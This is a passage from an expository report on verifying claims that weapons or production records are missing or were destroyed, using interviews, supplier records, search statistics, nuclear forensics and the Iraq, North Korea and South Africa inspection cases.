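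The interviewers should see each person separately, on the same day if possible, and ask everyone the same questions. It helps to begin with the normal routine, because people can rehearse a story about the main event but are less likely to have agreed on what a form looked like or who had the key to the cabinet. In the invented case of the 40 rockets, the interviewers could ask the storekeeper what form a soldier filled in to withdraw explosives, who signed it, and where the second copy went, and then ask about the night of the destruction. If the officer says nobody ever wrote such things down but the storekeeper describes the form, the inspectors know what to request.

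Honest witnesses misremember dates and quantities after several years, so small differences between their accounts prove little. Near-identical wording may mean that someone coached them. A disagreement over something both would probably remember, such as whether they burned the files indoors or in a field, is more serious. An account can be unreliable even when it draws on many witnesses. The Iraq Survey Group thought that Iraq should probably not have sent the UN its official account of the Scuds' destruction, because officials had apparently compiled it from interviews with more than 100 people who saw, or claimed to have seen, it.

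An interviewee's denial is weak evidence that no record exists when the inspected party chooses who attends the interview, sends an official to sit in, or frightens its staff. Iraq did not always produce the people inspectors asked for, and UNMOVIC described the difficulty of getting information without putting the person at undue risk for a mistake or an embarrassing remark. Iraqi scientists did not admit until 2004, after the government had fallen, that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a place Iraq had never declared. They told the Iraq Survey Group. A company employee usually risks his job rather than his life, but the company's lawyer may sit beside him.

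Interviews require an interpreter who knows the technology, working recording equipment, and time to compare notes. UN interviewers in the same room sometimes understood a person's answers very differently. UNMOVIC warned them against analyzing interpreted answers word by word, like court testimony, because the exact wording might be the interpreter's.

### Records held by outsiders

A state or company can destroy its own records more easily than those held by outsiders, such as foreign banks. Buying one machine from abroad may create a tender, a contract, a letter of credit, an insurance policy, a bill of lading and customs papers in two or three countries. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers, about 80 foreign bank branches and dozens of shipping companies involved in Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes up to 1990. For AI development, the outsiders would include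 chipmakers, electricity companies and data-centre landlords, and a cloud provider's billing data might also help.

The verifier starts with a transaction and lists everyone who handled the goods or the money. It then asks at least two of them for their records and compares these with the declaration. Sellers can sometimes also provide copies of requests they turned down. In Iraq, these requests helped inspectors see what the government had wanted and when, even if it never received the goods.

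These records can show how much material a party received, the part of the material balance it can most easily understate. The news agency JTA, citing the *New York Times*, reported that UNSCOM asked a handful of governments in December 1994 about sales of biological materials, then obtained papers on ten tons of growth media (nutrients for growing germs) from a British company. UNSCOM reportedly pressed Iraq until it admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germs for warfare.

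Purchase records can't show what the buyer did with the goods. A section of a US Senate report, *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, quotes an intelligence estimate that UNSCOM still thought Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted. Many goods have ordinary uses, such as the growth media that hospitals need. Outside records also contain little information about anything a state made from its own materials.

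Asking outsiders costs less than an inspection and doesn't require the inspected party's permission, but it does require the goodwill of other governments and companies. UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraq's foreign purchases, according to its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999). UNMOVIC thought it naive to expect full cooperation from private firms. A seller that broke export rules has a reason to say it kept no records. Even an honest seller may shred old invoices on schedule, so it is best to contact suppliers early.

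### How much an empty search proves

After these searches, the verifier may have found nothing, or may have found some documents without knowing how many remain. Three calculations can help, but each relies on assumptions that may not hold if someone deliberately hid records.

The simplest concerns events that the verifier already knows about. Suppose it has learned from other sources that a laboratory ran ten tests, each of which would have left a report. Let *n* be the number of tests and *q* the probability that the search would find any one report if it exists. The chance of missing one report is 1 − *q*, so the chance of missing all of them is

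(1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 0.3 and *n* is 10, this is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. A verifier who finds nothing therefore has good reason to doubt that all ten reports are in the files.

The result depends heavily on *q*. If *q* is 0.1, the same search would find nothing about 35% of the time. The verifier can estimate *q* by searching the same archive in the same way for records whose existence nobody disputes. If it looks for 20 reports on harmless tests and finds six, *q* is about 0.3 for those reports. It is probably lower for reports that somebody would want to hide.

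The formula also assumes independence, meaning that finding or missing one report does not change the chance of finding the next. But a person who hides one report will probably hide all ten. If there is a 20% chance that somebody did so, the chance of finding nothing becomes 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.028), or about 22%, and it never falls below 20% however many tests the verifier adds. A fire in the archive would have the same effect. An empty search is therefore good evidence that the reports are not in the ordinary files, but the verifier can't tell from it whether nobody wrote them or they were all hidden or destroyed.

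If the searches do find documents, the verifier can estimate how many they missed. Biologists have a similar problem when counting animals, so they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, used this method to judge how complete the bibliographies of literature reviews were and proposed it as a rule for deciding when to stop searching.

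Suppose one team of inspectors finds 120 relevant documents and another, working separately, finds 90, of which 45 are the same.

| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 45 | 75 |
| First team missed it | 45 | 75 (estimated) |

The first team found half of the second team's 90 documents. If it also found half of all the documents there are, its 120 documents are half of an estimated total of 240 (120 × 90 ÷ 45). The two teams have seen 165 different documents between them, which would leave about 75 that neither has seen. Allowing for chance, the 95% range for the total is about 200 to 275, so the teams could have missed as few as 35 documents or as many as 110.

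This method also requires the two searches to be independent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which derives formulas for the average number missed and its uncertainty, defines independence to mean that one searcher's finding an item does not affect the other's chance of finding it. This condition fails when animals become shy or tame after being handled, or when both teams use the same index to look for documents and so find the same easy ones. If the teams had 80 documents in common instead of 45, the estimated total would fall to 135, and they would appear to have missed only five.

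The opposite mistake can make an honest party look guilty. If the teams divide the buildings between them, they will find few documents in common, and the formula will give a high estimate of missing documents even if none are missing. It is better for both teams to cover the same files by different methods. For example, one team could use search terms while the other follows references and suppliers' records.

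Neither team can find files that an official has taken home. If there are 60 of them, the estimate is still 240, because it covers only documents that both teams had some chance of finding. An official who watches the first team work can also remove similar files before the second team arrives. That reduces the overlap and pushes the estimate up, so hiding files can make the estimate either too low or too high.

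The third calculation comes from lawsuits, in which each side may have to search millions of files for documents relevant to the case. Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, notes that the party handing over documents usually wants to produce as few as necessary. Its opponent therefore needs a way to check the files that nobody has reviewed. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers call the proportion of relevant documents among these files "elusion" and estimate it by reading a random sample of them.

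Suppose a million files remain unreviewed, and a reviewer reads 1,500 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the files were relevant, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1,500. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.2% of the files are relevant. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

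In a million files, 0.2% is still 2,000 documents, so a search that produced 2,000 relevant documents may have found only half of what was there. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people who sell and promote these methods have greatly exaggerated how accurately a sample can measure what a search found. Sampling is also a poor way to test whether a single record exists. If the destruction sheet is one of the million files, a sample of 1,500 has a 0.15% chance of including it.

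Repeating the test causes another problem. Under a common rule called "accept on zero", reviewers stop when a sample contains no relevant documents; otherwise, they continue the review and sample again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes them more likely to stop because of a lucky sample. If 0.2% of the documents are relevant, a sample of 1,500 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. With ten separate samples, the chance that at least one contains none is about 40%, even if reviewers find no more relevant documents between samples. The two sides should agree beforehand on how many samples to draw, and report all of them.

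A random sample represents only the files from which it was drawn. If an official moves incriminating files to another server before the sampling, the sample can't include them, and if he gives them misleading titles, a hurried reader may miss them. Files can also be excluded in a way that looks routine. If a party first discards everything that doesn't match its search terms and allows sampling only from the matches, nobody checks the discarded files. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* objects to the idea that review software needs testing but keyword searches and manual review don't.

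To limit these risks, the verifier should get a complete list of servers, folders and backups before saying what it is looking for, and should draw the sample itself. It can check the list against equipment purchases or old backup catalogues, though this will not reveal a disk in someone's desk.

### Choosing a few requests or visits

UN inspectors made 731 inspections in Iraq in less than four months, according to UNMOVIC, but most verifiers will have far fewer chances to inspect. The best request is one that would probably produce a different result if the claim were false. Asking a minister to confirm that no records exist is almost useless because he would say yes either way. Asking headquarters for its copy of a monthly return is better, particularly if headquarters has the returns for the months before and after.

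A few good searches can be more likely to find a record than many poor ones. One search with an 80% chance of finding an existing record does about as well as seven independent searches with a 20% chance each.

Verifiers should start with suppliers and former employees, because they can usually approach them without using up a formal request, and what they learn may show them which document or building to ask for. They should next seek evidence that won't last, such as logs that a system is about to overwrite or a witness who is leaving the country. It may also be worth using one request to ask for a document that they secretly have a copy of. If the party says it doesn't exist, the party is either lying or searching badly, and its other negative answers deserve less weight.

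If the verifier has no evidence pointing to particular sites, it should pick sites at random and keep the choice secret until the last moment. If it may visit four of a state's 20 depots and files are hidden at one of them, it has a 20% chance of visiting that depot. But someone can carry a folder out of a building in minutes, and UNMOVIC doubted that inspections alone, however fast, could stop a party from hiding or destroying papers.

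UNMOVIC advised future inspectors to limit declarations to key points. Inspectors may be tempted to ask for everything because they may not get another chance, and UN inspectors in Iraq collected a great deal of information this way that nobody ever used. Iraq had to spend time preparing it, and the inspectors had to log and file it.

### Having a neutral party search the files

Sometimes the verifier is not allowed to read the files because they contain military secrets, a company's model designs or customers' private messages. The two sides can then appoint an intermediary acceptable to both, such as a retired judge with technical assistants or a team of engineers from a country outside the dispute. This intermediary searches the files under a secrecy agreement and discloses only what both sides agreed to in advance. The intermediary might tell the verifier whether a document with a certain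 number exists or how many computing jobs ran in a given week, or provide a page with the secret parts blacked out.

The verifier can test such a search without seeing the files. It can give the searcher descriptions of several documents it already knows exist, mixed in with its real questions, and count how many the search finds. This also gives an estimate of *q* for the first calculation. The neutral party can also draw and read the random sample.

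The searcher should control the search software, not just receive its output from the inspected party. In large lawsuits, lawyers commonly use programs that learn from examples which documents are relevant. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) report that lawyers are increasingly anxious about this technology's lack of transparency. They conclude that abuse is possible but that the right review processes can prevent it, and they call for better measures of search quality.

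People could frustrate a search long before such software existed. *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* mentions lawyers who handed over masses of irrelevant documents or read requests too technically. A neutral searcher can prevent some of this by asking the verifier what a request was meant to cover and reading it that way.

The arrangement is slow and can be expensive, and the two sides may never agree on a person. Few people understand both the technology and the paperwork of a weapons programme, and an expert who does may have worked for one of the governments involved. The inspected party also has to believe that its secrets are safe. UNMOVIC observed that even cooperative countries hesitate to share sensitive information with an international body until that body has shown it can protect the information.

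A searcher who answers only agreed questions may also pass over a clue nobody thought to ask about, such as an unfamiliar name on a distribution list. The agreement should therefore let the searcher tell the verifier that a further question is worth asking, without revealing the contents. A neutral party can search only the files it is shown, so the verifier still needs its own evidence from suppliers, former staff or backup catalogues about which files should be there.

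## Rebuilding missing production records from physical evidence

When a search for documents fails, the verifier can sometimes measure what the documents would have recorded. This works best for nuclear material. A reactor changes atoms in its own structure, and an enrichment plant leaves behind uranium whose composition depends on what the plant made. Both traces last for thousands of years. Estimating past production from these traces is called nuclear archaeology. Other fields have cruder methods. Inspectors who dug up destroyed Iraqi bombs could count the remains, and a data centre's power use gives a rough limit on the computing it did.

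The idea of checking declarations against physical measurements goes back to the early 1990s. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, expected most states to declare their production honestly and their records to support the declarations, but he worried about the exceptions. People who knew a reactor well could hide fuel they had removed by inventing a consistent operating history, for example one in which the reactor was never refuelled. The same measurements can help when a state says it has no records, though probably with less precision.

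### From graphite to plutonium

Many plutonium-production reactors hold uranium fuel inside a large stack of graphite, which slows the neutrons down. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons. On average, one splits another nucleus and 0.4 are lost. Uranium-238 absorbs roughly one more and turns into plutonium-239 within days. Plutonium output therefore depends on how many neutrons the reactor produced, and is about one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day.

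A few neutrons hit impurities in the graphite instead. Calcium-40, for example, absorbs a neutron and becomes calcium-41, which barely exists in nature and has a half-life of about 103,000 years. The graphite stays in place when operators change the fuel, so calcium-41 builds up over the reactor's whole working life. For moderate exposures, the ratio of the two isotopes is

calcium-41 ÷ calcium-40 ≈ σ × Φ

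Here σ is the probability of absorption, expressed as an area (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres for calcium-40), and Φ is the total number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre. If a sample has a ratio of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, then Φ is 10²¹. After much heavier exposure, the reactor also destroys some of the calcium-41, and the formula needs a correction. Inspectors use the ratio because the amount of calcium varies so much. Graphite samples from Hanford, an American plutonium site, contained from 0.13 to 210 parts per million.

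One sample gives the neutron exposure at one point, and the centre of a reactor receives many more neutrons than the edge. Inspectors would therefore take samples at several dozen points and use a computer model of the core to calculate how much plutonium the reactor made.

Verifiers can also measure elements other than calcium. Fetter looked for isotopes that last at least a century, are almost absent from nature, don't escape as gas and couldn't have leaked out of the fuel. Only ten passed, including carbon-14. In graphite, however, carbon-14 forms from traces of nitrogen as well as from the carbon itself, and the amount of nitrogen varies while the reactor runs, so he preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59. For steel, he preferred nickel-59 and nickel-63.

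Fetter put the accuracy of the plutonium estimate at about 10%. Laboratories can measure the isotopes to within a few per cent, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the reactor's design, its operating record and the computer model. He assumed, however, that inspectors would have complete and genuine operating records to feed into the model. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) instead treats the graphite method as a direct measure of all the plutonium made in a core, with no need for other information. It cites a 1997 estimate by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for Trawsfynydd, a graphite reactor in Wales. The two sources disagree less than they appear to, because inspectors can measure neutron exposure without operating records but need some knowledge of what was in the fuel channels to convert that exposure into plutonium.

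A reactor can use its spare neutrons to make tritium from lithium instead of plutonium from uranium, and its graphite looks the same either way. Inspectors can check only that the declared amounts of both materials together fit the graphite's neutron exposure. This problem mainly affects heavy-water reactors, which made both materials in the United States.

An accuracy of 10% is more useful for a small programme than for a large one. For a reactor that made 30 kilograms, a 10% error is 3 kilograms, which is less than most estimates of what one bomb needs. For a country that made 50 tonnes, it is 5 tonnes.

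### Uranium tails and reprocessing waste

Uranium enrichment has no graphite to sample, so Fetter examined the tails, the uranium left over after a plant has removed much of the uranium-235. A tonne of tails containing 0.2% uranium-235 could be left over from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel, so a state could make the weapons-grade uranium and record the reactor fuel instead.

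Uranium-234, a rarer isotope, can show whether an enrichment plant made weapons-grade uranium or reactor fuel. It is lighter than uranium-235, so the plant removes it even faster, and the longer the chain of enrichment stages, the less uranium-234 ends up in the tails. Fetter calculated that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12% higher if the plant made weapons-grade uranium than if it made reactor fuel, a difference that a mass spectrometer can easily detect. But the share of uranium-234 in natural ore can also vary by more than 10% from place to place, so inspectors need a sample of the original ore or of the finished product. A plant that made both kinds of uranium at once would leave tails with an intermediate ratio, which many different production histories could explain.

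Tails can also be dated, since uranium-235 decays very slowly into protactinium-231. Hiding the tails from one secret production run might therefore leave a gap in the dates of the rest. But this method works only if the state shows inspectors its tails. Fetter estimated that hiding the tails from 10% of American production of highly enriched uranium would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes. Hiding the tails from a small programme would be easier. By his figures, the tails from 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium weigh about 4.5 tonnes, and a single American storage tank holds about 14 tonnes of depleted uranium hexafluoride.

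Waste from reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, is another source of evidence. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) develops a method for inferring how a reactor irradiated its fuel from isotope ratios in the waste. The method uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a "prior", a set of possible irradiation histories and how probable each seems before any measurement. It then raises the probability of histories that fit the measured ratios and lowers the probability of the others. Earlier studies had shown that this was possible in principle, but only in simulations.

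Verifiers can use surviving records to form the prior, the estimate they start from before considering the physical evidence. Suppose old logbooks suggest that a reactor made 30 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 6, and samples suggest 24, give or take 3. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is about 25 kilograms, give or take 2.7. It is closer to the samples because they are more precise. If somebody forged the logbooks, however, including them will bias the estimate while making it look more certain. Verifiers should therefore do the calculation with and without the records, and a large difference between the answers would be a reason to distrust the records.

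### Dating North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said it had done this once, in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small graphite reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors tested this account by working out when North Korea had separated the plutonium.

Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again from zero. After *t* years,

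americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

| Time since separation | Ratio | Date of separation if inspectors took the sample in mid-1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | Mid-1991 |
| 2 years | 0.10 | Mid-1990 |
| 3 years | 0.16 | Mid-1989 |

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 doesn't depend on the total amount of plutonium, so a smear too small to weigh may be enough. But a mixture can give a misleading age. Equal parts of plutonium separated one year ago and three years ago have a ratio of about 0.10, the same as plutonium separated two years ago. Americium left behind by a poor separation would also make the plutonium look older. Taking several samples from different places therefore helps.

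The IAEA's inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled freshly purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the americium in these samples suggested separate purification efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Two other results supported this. The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium North Korea had presented, although all of it had supposedly come from the same rods. The isotopes also implied that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed.

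The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) concludes that the plutonium and the waste didn't match each other, and that this was inconsistent with a single campaign. Its main text doesn't give the americium results or the three years.

North Korea replied that waste from a small separation experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It produced few operating records to support this. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the plutonium found in the glove boxes. That seems right, because old waste in a tank doesn't explain why glove boxes at the other end of the plant contained purified plutonium of three different ages.

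The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. The undeclared plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but it could be several kilograms if it came from the graphite reactor. The agency told its members that it could not rule out either "grams or kilograms".

Albright estimated from the isotopes that each tonne of used fuel contained 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium, but he couldn't tell from them how many tonnes the operators had taken out. He had no refuelling log to narrow the range, so he had to rely on the length of a reactor shutdown in 1989, which the American defence secretary had put at 100 days and another official at about 70. Albright judged that the operators could have removed between half the core and all of it, or 25 to 50 tonnes, containing 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium.

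The IAEA asked for historical records and for access to two sites that it believed held reprocessing waste. Satellite photographs described by Albright appear to show earth being piled around the lower floor of a two-storey building until only one storey was visible. North Korea said both sites were military and refused. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement.

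More evidence disappeared in the spring of 1994, when North Korea emptied the reactor. The inspectors wanted a few hundred rods from known positions in the core to check whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, or whether operators had replaced it in 1989. North Korea unloaded the rods quickly and offered to let the inspectors take samples from the storage pond afterward. The IAEA declined because nobody would know where in the core each rod had been, and isotope measurements would have been meaningless without that information.

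### The 18,822 pages

In May 2008, during talks on ending its nuclear programme, North Korea handed over the kind of operating records that inspectors had lacked. An American diplomat, Sung Kim, and three colleagues carried them across the border in seven cardboard boxes, as Space War's *US envoy briefs colleagues on NKorea plutonium documents* reported. The Washington Times (2008) reported a total of 18,822 pages. The Arms Control Association described the records as daily logs, production notes and receipts from the reactor and the reprocessing plant, dating back to 1986.

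Kim said the set appeared to be complete, but he spoke before experts had translated the pages, so he could have meant little more than that it had no obvious gaps. A stricter test would compare the logs with the isotopes in the glove-box samples. The records would conflict with the samples if the reactor log for 1989 showed only a few damaged rods leaving the core, or if the plant's log showed no separation in 1989 or 1991. Northwest Asian Weekly's *North Korea hints at transparency — then takes it away* (2008) reported that the documents covered reprocessing in 1990, 2003 and 2005. If that list is complete, the records repeated the 1992 declaration, but a short item in a community newspaper is weak evidence of what 18,822 pages contain.

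In June 2008 the *Washington Post* reported that the pages of North Korea's production records carried traces of highly enriched uranium, according to Christian Today's *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan*. This was surprising because the records concerned plutonium, and it was disputed whether North Korea had an enrichment programme at all. The *Post* relied on unnamed people familiar with intelligence findings. Even if they were right, the particles show only that the pages, or someone or something that touched them, had been near enriched uranium. They don't show who made the uranium or where, and they could have reached the pages years after a clerk wrote the entries.

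The report became more believable in November 2010, when North Korea showed visiting Americans a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Hecker (2011), one of the visitors and a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the plant was designed mainly to make fuel for civilian power, but that North Korea could readily convert it to make bomb material or could have a similar plant elsewhere. This does not prove that the particles on the paper came from such a plant.

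In December 2008, American negotiators failed to get North Korea to agree in writing to sampling. Without samples, inspectors couldn't compare North Korea's logs with the reactor's graphite, which should still have held a record of the reactor's total neutron exposure.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and some of the parts for a seventh. It then dismantled them, melted down the uranium and accepted IAEA inspections in September 1991. It declared its stock of highly enriched uranium but at first did not disclose the bombs. The agency's member states asked for confirmation that the declaration was complete.

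Most of the work concerned a pilot enrichment plant that had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989. The inspectors drew up a material balance for its uranium-235:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses

If South Africa had hidden some of its product, the right-hand side would be too small. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the first calculation showed an apparent discrepancy. The likely cause was the depleted uranium, or tails. The plant had accounted carefully for its enriched uranium but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the tails, which managers considered nearly worthless.

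In a hypothetical case, an enrichment plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and nearly all the uranium comes out as tails. If the tails contain 0.30% uranium-235, they account for about 298 kilograms of it, but if they contain 0.25%, they account for only about 249. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the tails concentration would therefore make some 50 kilograms of uranium-235 appear to be missing or in surplus.

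The inspectors could pursue the discrepancy only because the plant's records had survived. Many went back to the mid-1970s, although the safeguards rules required records to be kept for only five years. They included registers of feed and product, notes on which stages were running, and figures for electricity use since 1980. The inspectors made random checks across the whole period and looked closely at times when production had risen or fallen. They also analyzed many samples of the uranium.

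In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations among former inspectors, one recalls recreating 15 years of South African operations with hand calculators. South Africa would not let the original records leave the country but allowed the team to take some samples. The FBI and agencies from other countries examined the paper and ink, and all of them got the right dates. Fetter had suggested the same technique for old records. It can show that a page was not forged recently, but not whether its figures were true when written. The inspector was more impressed by the habits of the individual record-keepers, which he didn't think anyone could fake over so many pages.

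Four more visits and a closer study of shutdowns and chemical losses greatly reduced the discrepancy. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given its equipment and working hours. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that this estimate fitted the declared amount, and that the balance was consistent with the feed.

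Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy, before or after the reduction, so an outsider can't judge how much hidden uranium it could represent. South Africa refused to name its foreign suppliers and withheld the shipping documents for uranium it had imported, some of which had gone into the pilot plant. The feed figure therefore depended partly on South Africa's own records. A second discrepancy, at a larger plant that made low-enriched uranium for power stations, was still unresolved in September 1993. The agency had given it lower priority because that plant was not designed to make bomb material.

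A balance can also be right while the history behind it is incomplete. In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that anything was missing from the inventory, and as far as anyone knows, nothing was. But South Africa was still hiding that much of the uranium had been inside bombs. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalled that the inspectors already had doubts because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain.

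Visits and samples had a similar weakness. In 1992 the team went to Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and saw a metal building that officials described as a store and workshop. The team took environmental samples, which can reveal a nuclear explosion but are much less likely to reveal an unused test shaft, and reported no evidence of nuclear tests. No tests had taken place there, but six months later South Africa disclosed that it had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s.

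### The weapons papers that South Africa burned

On 17 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the documents on the weapons programme. They finished on 23 March, and the next day de Klerk told parliament that the bombs had existed. South Africa said it had destroyed all the programme's components, including drawings and computer software, according to NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023).

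The government had a defensible reason for burning its papers, since bomb designs could help another country build a bomb, but doing so the week before it confessed made its no-records claim look highly suspect. When the inspectors arrived in April, they still found logbooks showing how each weapon had been built, records of the enriched uranium removed from the bombs, brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and some damaged components. They matched numbers on the components with the logbooks. They also traced the enriched uranium from the weapons makers back to the atomic energy corporation that had supplied it, and concluded that all of it had been returned.

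South Africa also said nobody had ever kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because staff had considered it ordinary metal. It said nobody had documented the dismantling of the first device, which was built for demonstration, or of the early experimental ones either.

The first of these claims is fairly convincing. The pilot plant had handled depleted uranium just as casually, and natural or depleted uranium can't be used as the core of a bomb like South Africa's. The IAEA found that the metal returned after the programme ended agreed with summary records, and had no indication that substantial amounts were missing, but it couldn't check the transfers themselves. The claim about dismantling is harder to test, because even if every numbered part had turned up, an inspector could not tell whether somebody had once written a list of them.

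South Africa's openness after March 1993 helped the inspectors a great deal. It invited them to go anywhere at any time, and von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who all worked for the IAEA, later stressed how much the task had depended on access to closed plants and old operating archives. To estimate how much uranium was in the waste, the team still had to measure drums on a hillside that held thousands of them, as well as cobras and pythons. Perricos admitted that random sampling was difficult when a chosen drum was at the far end of the last row.

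The inspectors recommended that South Africa keep the surviving weapons papers for three months in case of further questions and then destroy them, because the information that let them check the dismantling could also help someone rebuild a bomb. Perricos and his colleagues eventually loaded the papers into large trucks, drove them into the desert and burned them. The South Africans said they had never allowed copies, for security reasons. Perricos had no way to confirm this, and said, "You can't guarantee there are no records."

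## Iraq's claim that weapons were destroyed without records

South Africa's government had logbooks to show inspectors and wanted the inspections to succeed. Iraq had far fewer records of the weapons it destroyed in 1991, and it had already deceived the inspectors it needed to convince. Its claim that the weapons were gone proved mostly true, but UN inspectors never managed to confirm it, and the question was still open when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

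### The secret destruction of 1991

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its prohibited weapons, including missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq declared some of them and hid the rest. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, later gave the Council these figures in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998):

| | Declared | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
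| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| "Special" warheads, for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | None | All |

In late June 1991 Iraq kept inspectors out of a military site at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, but they photographed undeclared nuclear equipment there. On 30 June the government formed a high-level committee under Tariq Aziz, later the deputy prime minister who dealt with UNSCOM. UNSCOM understood that this committee decided to destroy the hidden weapons in secret. That summer the Iraqis blew up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert and melted down other items. They told UNSCOM about the destruction in March 1992.

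Iraq told the Security Council in a letter of 17 November 1997 that the destruction of its weapons was "entirely unrecorded" and that "no written and no visual records were kept". It said it had not foreseen that it would need to prove the destruction to anybody. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) quotes the letter in an extract from Butler's briefing.

Iraq claimed that nobody had made records for any weapon at any site, so a single ledger was enough to refute it. An officer in the defence ministry's accounting section told inspectors that all the documents certifying the use or destruction of the missiles had existed until at least late 1992. He had then given them all to the officials who dealt with UNSCOM. Iraq handed over some of the documents, but at least two inventory diaries for 1991 were missing, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 20 November 1998 from the Executive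 Chairman* (1998). The diaries covered the period in which Iraq said it had destroyed its missile propellant. Iraq replied that it had searched hard for them and that they were apparently among the destroyed papers. That may have been true, but it differed from the claim in the 1997 letter.

### Iraq's explanation

Iraq's delegation told members of the Security Council on 2 June 1998 that the government had kept part of its missile force because it thought Iraq's existence was in danger after the war (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998, *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*). The delegation said that about two months later the government decided to destroy the hidden missiles before inspectors arrived, which seemed the best option at the time. It admitted that this had created a problem for the inspectors and had hurt Iraq. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003)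 records another explanation, that Iraq wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

Iraq said it had decided in May 1991 to remove all evidence that it had produced biological weapons. When it disclosed the secret destruction in 1992, it passed off the biological warheads and bombs as chemical ones. The delegation maintained that Iraq had since withheld "only information about their past existence", not weapons or agents. An inspector who catches a state withholding information can't easily tell whether it is also withholding weapons.

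The Iraqis also complained about the standard of proof, saying that UNSCOM had once proposed more interviews to make up for missing documents but would now accept only documents. At UNSCOM's request, Iraqi staff had filled in a table of monthly warhead production from memory, because the original records did not exist. UNSCOM then wanted records to support the table, and the delegation protested that Iraq had to provide "the unavailable".

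UNSCOM also refused to give Iraq a finite list of tasks, arguing that Iraq might complete it and still hold back material the inspectors didn't know about. This was a sensible precaution against a government that had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995, but it left Iraq with no way to finish even if it was now telling the truth.

The delegation's best evidence came from UNSCOM. In June 1995 the Commission had reported that it could not verify an account of every item because of war and secret destruction, but that it was confident Iraq had no significant chemical or missile capability left. It lost that confidence two months later, when Hussein Kamel defected. In 1996 UNSCOM set up a unit to investigate concealment. By Iraq's count, 16 UNSCOM teams had since carried out 133 inspections without finding a hidden weapon.

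### Counting the remains

The inspectors' most direct test was to dig for the remains of the weapons. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 45 special warheads, and by 1998 UNSCOM had identified the remains of 43 to 45 of them. Together with the 30 warheads that Iraq had declared in 1991, these accounted for almost all of the declared total of 75.

The count was less convincing than it looks because Iraq had interfered with the evidence. It admitted that in 1992 it had added pieces of conventional warheads to the declared sites to make the numbers match. In August 1997 inspectors found pieces of special warheads in a pit at Nibai that Iraq had not declared as a destruction site for them. Iraq said a farmer had dug the pieces up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later it admitted that the pit was a separate destruction site. It said the pit held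 ten warheads, all chemical, but inspectors found 15 and thought they were most probably biological.

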